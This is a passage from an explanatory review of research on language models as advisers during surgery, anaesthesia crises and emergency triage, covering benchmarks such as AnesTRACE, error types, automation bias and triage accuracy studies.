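# Language models as advisers in surgery and emergencies: how reliable they are and who is responsible

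## What language-model guidance in the operating room is

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A vision-language model also takes images or video. During an operation, these systems can offer guidance, which means a statement about what is happening to the patient or what to do next that comes in time to affect the decision. An anaesthetist might upload a picture of the monitor and ask why the blood pressure is falling. A program connected to the surgeon's camera might give a warning without being asked, which is called a proactive alert. Researchers have so far tried both mainly on recorded cases. Most of the AI in live surgery does one narrow job, such as outlining an organ on video, and does not converse.

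### Who decides, and on what information

A Dutch operating team has at least five members: a surgeon, an anaesthetist, an anaesthesia assistant and two operating assistants, who hand over instruments or fetch what the sterile team needs (Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues, 2023, *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams*). The surgeon decides whether to operate and how. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and manages breathing, circulation, drugs and fluids. Verhoeff and colleagues asked 106 staff who was responsible for 23 common tasks. The staff agreed on the tasks that a protocol assigned, but their answers varied on the others.

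The division of roles between surgeon and anaesthetist also shifts during a case. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* (Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) recommends that the anaesthetist take the lead when the heart stops, because the surgeon is then focused on the wound. A sudden collapse may require a clamp across the aorta, which the surgeon places but the anaesthetist may have to call for. Advice about falling blood pressure can therefore concern both the anaesthetist, who is watching the monitor, and the surgeon, who is watching the bleeding.

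The monitor supplies most of the live data. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring* summarises the 2020 American standard, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists amended in October 2025. Under general anaesthesia, the standard requires continuous measurement of blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and the heart's electrical trace, with blood pressure and heart rate measured at least every five minutes. Some of these signals are single numbers, and others are waveforms whose shape also carries information. Major operations add an ultrasound probe in the gullet that shows the heart beating (transoesophageal echocardiography) and monitors that estimate how much blood the heart pumps. Ventilators and infusion pumps report their own settings. In keyhole surgery, the endoscope also supplies the video that the surgeon works from.

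### How the data reach a model, and how advice comes back

The simplest way to give a language model data from the operating room is to show it a picture of the monitor. Kahyaoglu, Kaygisiz and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Point-in-Time Interpretation of Advanced Hemodynamics*, did this with GPT-5 in ChatGPT for five liver transplant patients. They typed in each patient's age, diagnosis, laboratory results and similar background, with a numbered list of ten stages of the operation. Then they uploaded screenshots stage by stage in a single conversation, each time asking for an interpretation and suggestions that took the earlier stages into account. The operations took place in October 2025 and the uploads in early November, so nobody received the advice during surgery. The team calls the work a proof of concept, not a test of real-time support. Each screenshot shows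 only one moment, so the model doesn't receive information about what happened between stages unless someone types it in.

Software can instead turn the measurements into text. *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of anaesthesia tests built from recorded operations, represents the patient's state at time t as S = (C, M, O). C is the patient and the procedure, M is the treatment under way, and O is the measurements and trends from a fixed window ending at t, plus any events and test results available by then. The time t is a decision point, a moment when a change in the patient's state may call for reassessment or a new action, whether or not the real team acted. With a text summary, the model doesn't have to read numbers off a screen, but some person or program has already chosen what to include.

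Video is too large to give to a model whole, so systems sample it. *SurgStream* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes one frame per second. At each step, its vision-language model receives the last 32 frames, a written memory of what came before and any open question, and then either stays silent, stands by, replies or writes to its memory. The memory consists of short records of instrument, action and target (grasper, retract, gallbladder), which the system condenses into one summary when a phase of the operation ends. This memory lets it answer a question about a surgical clip placed half an hour earlier. The similarly named *SurgStreamer* (2026) handles a standing request to watch for an event, and every second it outputs "no alert", "uncertain" or "alert". It may use only the frames up to that second, because a program working during an operation cannot look ahead as one analysing a finished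 recording can.

A model can also fetch data through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that other software carries out. In the longer *AnesTRACE* cases, the model starts with the procedure, the time and the current trends. It may then request the patient's history, the drugs being given and their rates, new test results, the last treatment on record and its own earlier advice. It can also search drug labels, guidelines, a textbook and the research literature. After submitting a recommendation, the model receives the next part of the patient's record. The recommendation has no effect on that record, so the test can be used to judge advice on a changing case but cannot show what would have happened if anyone had followed it.

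In all these tests, any advice came back as text. That may suit an anaesthetist, but a surgeon's hands and eyes are busy, so some groups have tried speech. Park, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical Agent Orchestration Platform for Voice-directed Patient Data Interaction*, built a voice assistant for robot-assisted surgery that transcribes a command, corrects the transcript, chooses the right function and runs it. Of 240 commands, 65.8% were processed correctly at every step. Later steps corrected many early errors, such as "CT" transcribed as "city", which raised success on a single attempt to 89.2%. Letting the user repeat a rejected command raised it to 95.8%. In 2025 Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues, in *LLMs Enable Context-Aware Augmented Reality in Surgical Navigation*, reported using GPT-3.5 to control a surgeon's headset display by voice, including during a real pancreatic operation.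 Both systems fetch and display information but give no clinical advice, so their success rates measure how well they carry out commands and don't test medical judgement.

### Where an error can enter

Suppose a patient is bleeding, nobody has noticed, and the blood pressure drops. The model may take the wrong figure from the screenshot (a reading error). It may read the right figure but attribute the drop to the anaesthetic (interpretation). It may identify the bleeding but recommend only a drug that raises the pressure, without mentioning that the surgeon should be told (choice of action). Good advice may come too late (timing) or appear on a screen behind the person who needs it (delivery). The clinician may also dismiss good advice or follow bad advice (uptake).

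To separate errors in reading plots from other errors, Huang and colleagues gave models the same cases both as plots and as text. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made safety errors in 42.7% of its answers from plots and 27.7% of its answers from text. The rate fell by about a third, but many errors remained even when the model had the facts in writing. Interpreting the readings can also be difficult. While a heart-lung machine does the work of the heart, for example, the usual thresholds for a dangerous reading may not apply, and Huang and colleagues had to write special rules for such periods.

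A safety error is advice that experts or a scoring rubric class as seriously harmful, including a dangerous omission or delay. Studies set the threshold differently. Huang and colleagues grade answers as safe, minor, major or critical and count the last two grades as safety errors, while Kahyaoglu and colleagues use a three-point risk scale on which only the top score marks a clear danger to the patient. The two studies' percentages are therefore not comparable.

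Latency is the time from a question or event to a usable answer. P95 latency, the time within which 95% of answers arrive, is often more informative than the average, which can hide an occasional very slow answer. There is no agreed limit on how long an answer can take, and the 30-second limit in *AnesTRACE* came from an anaesthetist working with the team.

The main hazard when clinicians decide whether to follow a model's advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against one's own evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. Emergencies probably make this worse, because checking a fluent paragraph of advice takes slow reasoning, which is harder under stress. Alexandrino and colleagues describe how stress pushes clinicians away from such reasoning and towards quick decisions by pattern recognition, and they recommend deliberate pauses as a remedy.

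### Four uses of AI that are easy to confuse

A clinician can type a question into a general chatbot, which has no information about the patient beyond what the clinician types or uploads. *Large Language Models in Surgery* (Denham, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly reviews other uses of these tools, namely clinical notes, chart summaries, messages to patients and research. It covers little that happens during an operation.

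A purpose-built assistant receives live data through a connection and can follow the case without anyone describing it. *SurgStream* and the tool-using models in *AnesTRACE* are research versions, both run on recordings. Language-model guidance means both the chatbot and the connected assistant. The connection also matters legally, because software's inputs help determine whether the law treats it as a medical device.

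Task-specific models are the nearest comparison. One kind marks a structure on the surgeon's video. Another predicts low blood pressure. *AI-supported non-invasive measurement for intraoperative hypotension reduction*, a trial protocol, describes how anaesthetists will treat one group of patients with the help of such a prediction and the other by the hospital's usual procedure. Because these models are used in the same room, on the same data and by the same busy people, researchers can learn a good deal from them about how to deliver guidance and whether staff will use it. They can learn much less about the quality of a language model's advice, since a program that outputs a risk score cannot make errors such as recommending the wrong drug.

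A robot that acts on its own is different, because no person decides whether to act on its output. Such robots are also not yet part of ordinary practice. *Specialised Competencies and Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Care* describes AI in robotic surgery as still assistive, with functions such as repositioning the camera and filtering out tremor under the surgeon's oversight.

### Gallbladder removal and the critical view of safety

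Much of the research on surgical video concerns gallbladder removal, a common operation. The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the surgeon puts a camera and long instruments through small openings in the abdomen, clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. *Critical view of safety faster and safer technique during laparoscopic cholecystectomy?* points out that nothing else needs cutting. Safety therefore depends on identifying the duct and artery with certainty.

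The classic disaster is to mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* lists the possible consequences: repeated procedures, reconstruction of the bile ducts, recurrent infection, a shorter life and legal trouble for the surgeon. Inflammation and unusual anatomy make this error more likely.

In 1995 the surgeon Steven Strasberg introduced a check to prevent it, called the critical view of safety. *Scale and Safety* gives its three conditions. The surgeon has cleared the fat and other tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, its duct (the cystic duct) and the liver. The lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver bed. The surgeon can see the cystic duct and artery, and no other structures, entering the gallbladder. The surgeon clips and cuts only after meeting all three conditions. For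 the around 10% of patients in whom this view cannot be attained, "not achieved" is the correct answer from a model and a signal to change the plan.

Estimates of how often surgeons injure a bile duct range from 0.08–0.3% in *Scale and Safety* to as much as 1.5% in *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy*. Large studies covering about a million operations put the rate near 0.23%. At that rate, a thousand operations produce two or three injuries, far too few to show whether an AI tool prevents them. Researchers can much more easily measure whether a model recognises the critical view, but that doesn't show whether fewer patients are harmed.

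### Why a correct answer is not yet reliable advice

A high score on written questions shows that a model usually picks a good answer when the facts are complete and tidy. In an operation, the facts arrive piecemeal and the right answer changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of safety errors of any model in *AnesTRACE*, at 3.4% when it gave one answer to a written summary and 17.5% when it had to follow a case through several decision points. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 9.4% to 24.3%. Change over time may not explain the whole rise, because the models also had to request much of their information in the longer cases. A trained AI grader also assigned the ratings, and it agreed only partly with anaesthetists. Still, the single-answer score would have been a poor guide to performance on the longer task.

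A correct statement can be useless if it comes at the wrong time. In their scoring, Ma and colleagues therefore count an alert that a new phase has begun only if it comes within ten seconds of the change, and a reminder to prepare for the next phase only if it comes in the minute before that phase starts.

Then someone has to use the advice, and testing the model alone cannot measure how they use it. The result depends on who receives the advice, what else that person is doing and whether they can check it. In the Dutch hospitals that Verhoeff and colleagues surveyed, one anaesthetist supervises two operating rooms at a time, so the person best able to judge a recommendation may be in the other room when it appears.

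## Tests on written cases: operating-room crises and emergency triage

The simplest way to test a model's advice is to describe a patient in writing, ask once what to do, and mark the reply. This puts no patient at risk and gives every model the same facts. The systems in this section are all language models working from text, except for some of the tools in one review of primary-care triage.

### Seven crises from an emergency manual

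The Stanford Emergency Manual is a book of checklists for dangerous events during surgery. Cohen's (2026) *Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"* reports that Hurley, Corbitt and colleagues turned seven of the manual's crises into short written cases and gave them to 22 language models. Each model had to answer as an anaesthetist would, naming the emergency, listing the urgent steps and saying what to prepare for next. Three of the researchers marked the replies against a rubric for each crisis, taking points off for harmful advice, and their marks agreed closely.

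The models did best on two forms of cardiac arrest, asystole (no electrical activity in the heart) and pulseless ventricular tachycardia (a heartbeat too fast to pump blood). They did worse on airway fire, in which the breathing tube or windpipe burns, and on local anaesthetic toxicity, in which a numbing drug reaches the bloodstream and can cause seizures or stop the heart. In general, they scored higher on emergencies that any hospital doctor might meet than on those specific to anaesthesia.

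The training text is a likely reason. Instructions for cardiac arrest appear in many courses, leaflets and websites, while few people outside operating rooms write about airway fires. Local anaesthetic toxicity poses a further problem because its treatment differs from that of an ordinary cardiac arrest, in which an adult gets 1 mg of adrenaline at a time. Guidelines for local anaesthetic toxicity call for less than a tenth of that dose in most adults, together with an infusion of fat emulsion that helps draw the anaesthetic out of the heart. A model that recommended the standard treatment would advise too much adrenaline and omit the fat emulsion.

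Models with extra medical training (fine-tuning) did worse than the larger general models they came from. *AnesBench* (2025), a set of anaesthesia questions graded by the kind of thinking they need, may explain why. Fine-tuning alone improved recall of facts but was not enough to improve harder, multi-step reasoning. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model sold as "medical" will do better in a crisis. The small models did poorly, but among the rest, larger models were not always better.

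OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first of 22 models and Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked last. Both date from 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models a hospital could use now, and the gap in performance between common and rare crises may have narrowed since. Ranking first also doesn't show that an anaesthetist could safely follow o1-preview's advice.

### What one missing step can do

Malignant hyperthermia was another of the seven crises. In people with an inherited trait, some anaesthetic gases and the muscle relaxant suxamethonium set off a runaway reaction in the muscles, which burn energy and produce heat, acid and carbon dioxide. The anaesthetist usually sees exhaled carbon dioxide rise although the ventilator is working normally. The heart races and the muscles may stiffen, but the fever can come late.

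The anaesthetist stops the gas, calls for help and asks the surgeon to finish as quickly as possible. The team gives pure oxygen at a high flow and ventilates the patient faster to clear the carbon dioxide and the remaining gas, and uses an intravenous drug to keep the patient asleep. Someone fetches and mixes dantrolene, the drug that stops the reaction inside the muscle. The usual first dose is about 2.5 mg per kilogram, repeated until the signs settle. The team also cools the patient and treats the high potassium, which leaks from damaged muscle and can stop the heart.

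A model that lists all of this except the dantrolene would score 90% on a rubric of ten equally weighted steps. But the patient could die, because the other nine steps mostly treat the effects of the reaction without stopping it. A wrong dose can do the same damage and look much more convincing. A 70 kg adult needs about 175 mg, which is nine of the common 20 mg vials. A misplaced decimal point would make this 17.5 mg, less than one vial, and a hurried reader might not notice. Advice can also do harm by adding a step. Verapamil, a drug that slows a racing heart, can raise potassium dangerously in a patient who has also had dantrolene.

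Penalties for harmful advice, like those Hurley and colleagues used, catch the added verapamil. They catch the missing dantrolene only if the rubric also counts a vital omission as harm or gives that step far more weight than the others.

Good written instructions for malignant hyperthermia already exist. *Malignant Hyperthermia in PICU*, a review about children in intensive care, points to guidelines with checklists and notes that using checklists improved overall performance. Many hospitals also have their own version, with telephone numbers and the location of the dantrolene, which a general chatbot cannot know. A fair test would therefore compare a model with a clinician using the checklist, not one working from memory. The model could add most by helping to identify the crisis, since clinicians need to know what it is before they can choose the right checklist.

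### Recognising a failing flap and deciding what to do

Surgeons' emergencies have had less attention. Holm, Berner and colleagues (2026) tested one of them in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support in simulated free flap Re-exploration*. A free flap is tissue that surgeons move from one part of the body to another, for example to rebuild a jaw after cancer, joining its artery and vein to vessels at the new site. If a clot or a kink blocks those vessels, the tissue dies unless the surgeons reopen the wound in time. They reoperate on 5–25% of flaps, mostly within 48 hours.

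The team wrote 30 cases, half set during the operation and half after it. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Microsoft Copilot for the diagnosis, the likely cause and the next steps. Four consultant microsurgeons rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them.

All three models recognised the problem well. In the postoperative cases, their average ratings for diagnosis ranged from 4.75 to 4.92. Ratings for recommended management varied more, from 4.17 for Copilot to 4.87 for Gemini, a statistically significant difference. In the cases set during surgery, the difference in management ratings fell just short of significance. The surgeons rarely judged a reply potentially harmful.

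Holm and colleagues argue that naming the problem is easier than managing it. The surgeon also has to choose the first step, tell the team how urgent it is and call for the right help while the tissue can still be saved. Even the high average ratings for management advice need some caution, because the four surgeons who rated the answers often disagreed. For ChatGPT's postoperative management advice, their agreement was only 0.11 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa also falls when nearly every rating is high, so the figure may overstate their disagreement. No surgeon answered the cases, so the study cannot show whether the models did better or worse than a clinician would have.

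### Examination marks and invented facts

By late 2025, the leading models could comfortably pass anaesthesia examinations. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) gave 437 multiple-choice questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The questions came from the French examination for nurse anaesthetists, the European diploma for doctors and the diploma's practice papers. The models' average marks ranged from 86% to 94%, above the diploma's pass mark.

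Two examiners also looked for hallucinations, which they defined as false, invented or unsupported medical information in a reply that otherwise reflected the question's meaning. They found hallucinations in 11% to 20% of replies, depending on the model and the examination, with no significant difference between models. They attributed other errors to confusion over the wording of the question.

The marking scheme explains how models could earn such high marks while making so many errors. Each question had four to six options, any number of which could be right, and a model earned credit for every option it classified correctly. A reply with one false statement and four true ones therefore scored 80%. On the diploma questions, average marks were 86% to 89%, although the examiners recorded a hallucination or a confusion in 38% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, assuming that no reply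 fell into both groups. Partial credit is more suitable for marking students than for judging advice in a crisis, where one wrong drug may matter more than five correct steps.

The examiners classified errors only in replies that had lost marks, so their count could have left out false explanations given for correct answers. That would matter in practice, because clinicians will probably read the explanation when deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

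### Second opinions on real emergency patients

Unlike invented cases, emergency department records describe real patients and are written by busy staff before anyone knows the diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. They cut off each record at three points: arrival, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians listed the possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing the source. When asked to guess whether a person or a machine had written a list, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

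When patients arrived, o1's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases (51 patients), compared with 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians. The model's advantage was therefore clearest when the record contained the least information, which is also when staff are under the most pressure.

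This is the strongest result in favour of language models among the written-case studies, because it uses real records, a blinded comparison and a human baseline. However, it concerns diagnosis, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first, where the patient should go and what to do at once. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, objected for the same reason to a press release that said the model beat doctors in "emergency room decisions". Wei Xing, a mathematician, noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model misdiagnosed. An average of 67% would be much less reassuring if the errors were concentrated among, for example, older people with unusual symptoms.

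The same paper reports two smaller experiments. In the first, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points on five written cases about what to do next, while physicians in an earlier study, using their ordinary reference sources, had earned 34%. So a model can do well on management as well as diagnosis, at least when the case is written out and time is not short. In the second, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss were identified in 18 teaching cases, again using only what was known on arrival. This measure is closer to safety in emergency work, and on it o1-preview did not do significantly better than physicians.

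### Sorting real patients by urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Rating the urgency too low (under-triage) can delay lifesaving treatment, and rating it too high (over-triage) uses up staff and beds that others need.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with doctors' decisions, covering 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. There, 25 physicians had assigned the patients to one of five triage levels. Seven language models chose a level for each patient from the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed best with the physicians, with a kappa of 0.47, conventionally considered moderate agreement. Gemini 2.5 was close behind. GPT-5 reached 0.26 in its slower "Thinking" mode and 0.18 in its "Instant" mode.

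Most of the disagreement was over-triage. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model at picking the right clinic, but while it did well with eye problems and children, it did poorly with the "shock room" for critically ill patients. When predicting who would need a hospital bed, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted.

A model that disagrees with the physicians is not always wrong. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. The physicians in Thessaloniki could also see the patients, and signs such as a grey, sweating face may not have been recorded in the notes. But Nedos and colleagues left out replies that did not fit the required format. These made up 9.6% of cases for DeepSeek, the model with the best agreement,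 and an emergency department would still have to triage those patients.

In a still larger study, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 visits and asked which of the two children was sicker, without using triage levels. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and did better when the two children differed more. This might help to order a waiting list, but it doesn't show how often the model would put a dangerously ill child at the back of the queue.

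### ChatGPT Health and two missed emergencies

Members of the public also ask chatbots how urgent their symptoms are, with no clinician involved. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to answer consumers' health questions. A month later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published a widely noticed test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and made 16 versions of each of the resulting 60 cases by varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In each of its 960 replies, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

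In clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 replies (52%). It also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 64 replies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot missed no emergencies. The 33 misses are therefore weak evidence about emergencies in general. They are better evidence that the chatbot has trouble with emergencies that become obvious only when one considers how the patient's condition is likely to develop.

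In the asthma case, for example, the patient had used an inhaler four times without relief and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. The chatbot correctly identified the raised level as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then reasoned that it did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. People in an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. Anaesthetists have to read their monitors similarly, because even a slightly abnormal reading can be alarming if it is getting worse.

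Adding test results and other findings raised accuracy from 55% to 78% across all the clear cases, but it did not clearly reduce under-triage in the emergencies. The under-triage rate there was 56% with the findings and 47% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In some ketoacidosis replies, the chatbot treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, although neither rules out the emergency.

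Mentioning that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor also affected the recommendation, which changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% otherwise. Most of the changed recommendations stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. Still, such remarks are common in operating rooms, and a colleague's premature reassurance could influence the advice of a model that listens to the team.

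### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to answer with a single letter and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these constraints mattered. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the original cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

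With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the emergency cases in 17% of their replies, all of them to the version of the asthma case without test results. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's own style and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a letter.

The rise to 50% came largely from the scoring. Every free reply counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which the scorers placed in the 24–48 hour category because it fell short of "go now". In these emergency cases, 60% of the free replies also made the urgency depend on something the patient should check or report, which a single-letter answer cannot do. For instance, some advised going to hospital immediately if a symptom was present.

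In an earlier experiment by the same group, requiring a letter as the answer made three of five models look more dangerous rather than safer. On the group's own asthma case, these models chose the emergency letter in 0% to 24% of attempts but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in words. A single under-triage rate therefore cannot represent a model, and a test should use the format in which people will receive the advice. For an operating room, that probably means free text or speech, with the clinician able to answer follow-up questions.

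Who is asking also makes a difference. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reference tool for physicians failed as ChatGPT Health had, and concluded that its triage errors leaned towards caution. When an error concerns one patient, too much caution is better than too little. During surgery, though, excessive caution has its own risks, since an unnecessary call to stop operating prolongs the anaesthetic and may leave a wound open for longer.

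The correct answer can also depend on how a study defines an emergency. *Postoperative complication management* defined one as a sudden and immediate threat to life with failing or threatened vital functions. It did not count a leaking bowel join or a small warning bleed after surgery as emergencies, so a model that called the leak an emergency would have been marked wrong, even though many surgeons would want to hear about either complication at once.

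### Newer models, fewer false alarms

Later tests, with newer models and different cases, mostly report fewer missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In a small sample of 50 high-risk replies from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 11 (22%).

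The most current comparison is Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), which covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model read 900 summaries of computer-generated patients, like those a family doctor might write, and could flag one dangerous condition for the clinician. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, missed 49%.

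The same two leading models that missed few serious cases also raised an alarm in about 27% of the harmless ones. The older GPT-5.2 missed 2.0% of the serious cases, no worse than the newest models, but raised an alarm in 40% of the harmless ones. On this test, the top models have recently improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. This is a useful improvement because clinicians tend to ignore a system that often gives false alarms.

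The test has some weaknesses. Cortico builds clinical software, so it has a commercial interest in the field. The answers it treated as correct rested partly on reviews by AI models, some of which were also being ranked. The company also set aside cases whose right answer was unclear from the summary. In an earlier audit, 27% of model replies to set-aside cases were unsafe, compared with 15% of replies to the cases it kept. The 2% figure is therefore probably too low for complicated patients.

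A test's mix of cases can also make a model look better than it is. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached 89% accuracy overall, but half of the 50 cases needed the emergency department. A rule that sent every patient there would have been 50% accurate and missed no one who needed emergency care.

Readers also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to spot its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The rating was "high" in 96% of replies, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

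Evidence from actual use comes mostly from primary care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, covers AI triage tools in general, not only language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% of assessments, and no study attributed serious harm to the tool. In one study, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, so even if the advice was correct, it may have protected few of them.

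### What a written case leaves out

The person who writes a case does part of the clinical work before a model sees it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the messages in the ChatGPT Health test included exact durations, the number of inhaler doses and, in half the cases, measurements with their normal ranges. Real patients rarely provide all that. A surgical equivalent would be a note that the suction bottle holds 900 ml of blood and the pulse has been rising for ten minutes. Whoever writes that note has already noticed the bleeding, connected it with the pulse and left out many readings that did not matter. In a real operation, noticing the problem is often the hard part. Brodeur and colleagues similarly warn that results on their teaching cases, which clinicians had tidied up, may overstate how well models would do on messy data.

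A written case also doesn't change over time as a real patient's condition does. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage test for chatbots that patients use, is based on the observation that one snapshot cannot show whether a system changes its advice when new information arrives. Holm and colleagues make a similar point about their flaps, whose colour, swelling and blood flow would in reality change from hour to hour, and each change would affect the decision to operate again. A fall in blood pressure soon after the start of an anaesthetic is often due to the drugs, so a first recommendation to treat it as such may be right. If the pressure then fails to respond, the same recommendation becomes dangerous. Unlike the longer *AnesTRACE* cases, a single question can't show whether a model would drop its first idea.

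Finally, these tests involve no time pressure. The scores above don't depend on how long a model took to reply, although a model that reasons at length before answering may score higher because of it. They also don't depend on how long a person would need to read the reply, or on what that person would do if it were wrong. In malignant hyperthermia, it takes several people to mix nine vials of dantrolene quickly. Yet a reply that first mentions the drug in its eleventh paragraph can earn full marks on a rubric, even if the anaesthetist would have stopped reading before reaching it.

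## Tests on anaesthesia monitors and device data

Two studies from 2026 gave language models data from real operations, and their results seem to conflict. In January, Kahyaoglu and colleagues reported anaesthetists' ratings of GPT-5's comments on monitor screenshots from liver transplants. More than 90% of the ratings were satisfactory, and only 1.2% marked a clear danger to the patient. In September, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, made a major or critical safety error in 17.5% of its treatment decisions when it followed patients through part of an operation. The two teams tested different moments and marked the answers differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

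### Fifty screenshots from liver transplants

In a liver transplant, the surgeons clamp the large veins around the old liver, remove it, connect the new one and release the clamps. This last step, called reperfusion, can make the blood pressure drop suddenly, so the anaesthetist needs more than the usual monitor. The screenshots also showed readings from a PiCCO device, which uses the shape of the pulse in an artery to estimate how much blood the heart pumps. The device also helps show whether the patient needs fluid and whether fluid is collecting in the lungs.

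Five transplant anaesthetists rated each of GPT-5's 50 replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and fit with the stage of the operation. For each quality, 91% to 94% of the 250 ratings were a 4 or a 5. The raters found no invented readings, although GPT-5 mislabelled the screenshot or stage three times. On a separate risk scale, 86% of ratings were "safe", 12.8% were "needs caution" and three ratings (1.2%) were "dangerous".

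The three "dangerous" ratings concerned treatment, not misreading of the monitor. The experts objected to giving too little fluid, or giving it too late, to a patient who clearly needed it, and to drugs to strengthen the heartbeat that did not suit the patient's condition. Each rating was for a different reply, so at least one expert saw a clear danger in 6% of the replies. In each case the other four experts disagreed. Nobody had written reference answers beforehand, so the study cannot show who was right.

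Agreement among the raters was generally low, at 0.23 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This is partly because nearly all the marks were high, as with the flap cases that Holm and colleagues tested. The raters also knew that the text came from ChatGPT, which could have made them more lenient or harsher.

The weakest replies were mostly to screenshots taken around reperfusion. One patient's screenshot from the moment of reperfusion had the lowest average mark, 3.93, and screenshots taken just before reperfusion received several low ratings in three of the five patients. The study excluded emergency transplants and patients who arrived from intensive care already on a breathing tube, so it probably included fewer unstable patients than a transplant unit would see. Kahyaoglu and colleagues interpret the high marks cautiously, taking "acceptable" to mean plausible and free of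 major errors rather than as good as an experienced transplant anaesthetist's advice.

### What AnesTRACE asks of a model

*AnesTRACE* separately tests language models' ability to read the data, choose a treatment and track changes in the patient's condition, so that researchers can see which ability a failure comes from.

The perception test has 817 questions about ultrasound images and videos of the heart and 1,000 about waveforms and trend plots. GPT-6 Astra read values off the plots correctly 91.5% of the time. It did less well at identifying which measurements were abnormal, scoring 64.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings. When it had to draw a box around a structure in the heart, the overlap between its box and the expert's averaged only 32% of the area the two covered together, though this was still the best result of any model.

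In the single-decision test, a model gets a written summary of the patient at one decision point. It must predict the most important deterioration in the next five minutes, make a diagnosis, choose a treatment and plan when to reassess. The test has 493 decision points from 467 operations. In the test of successive decisions, the model starts with only part of the information and has to request the rest. This test has 517 decisions across 167 episodes from 124 operations.

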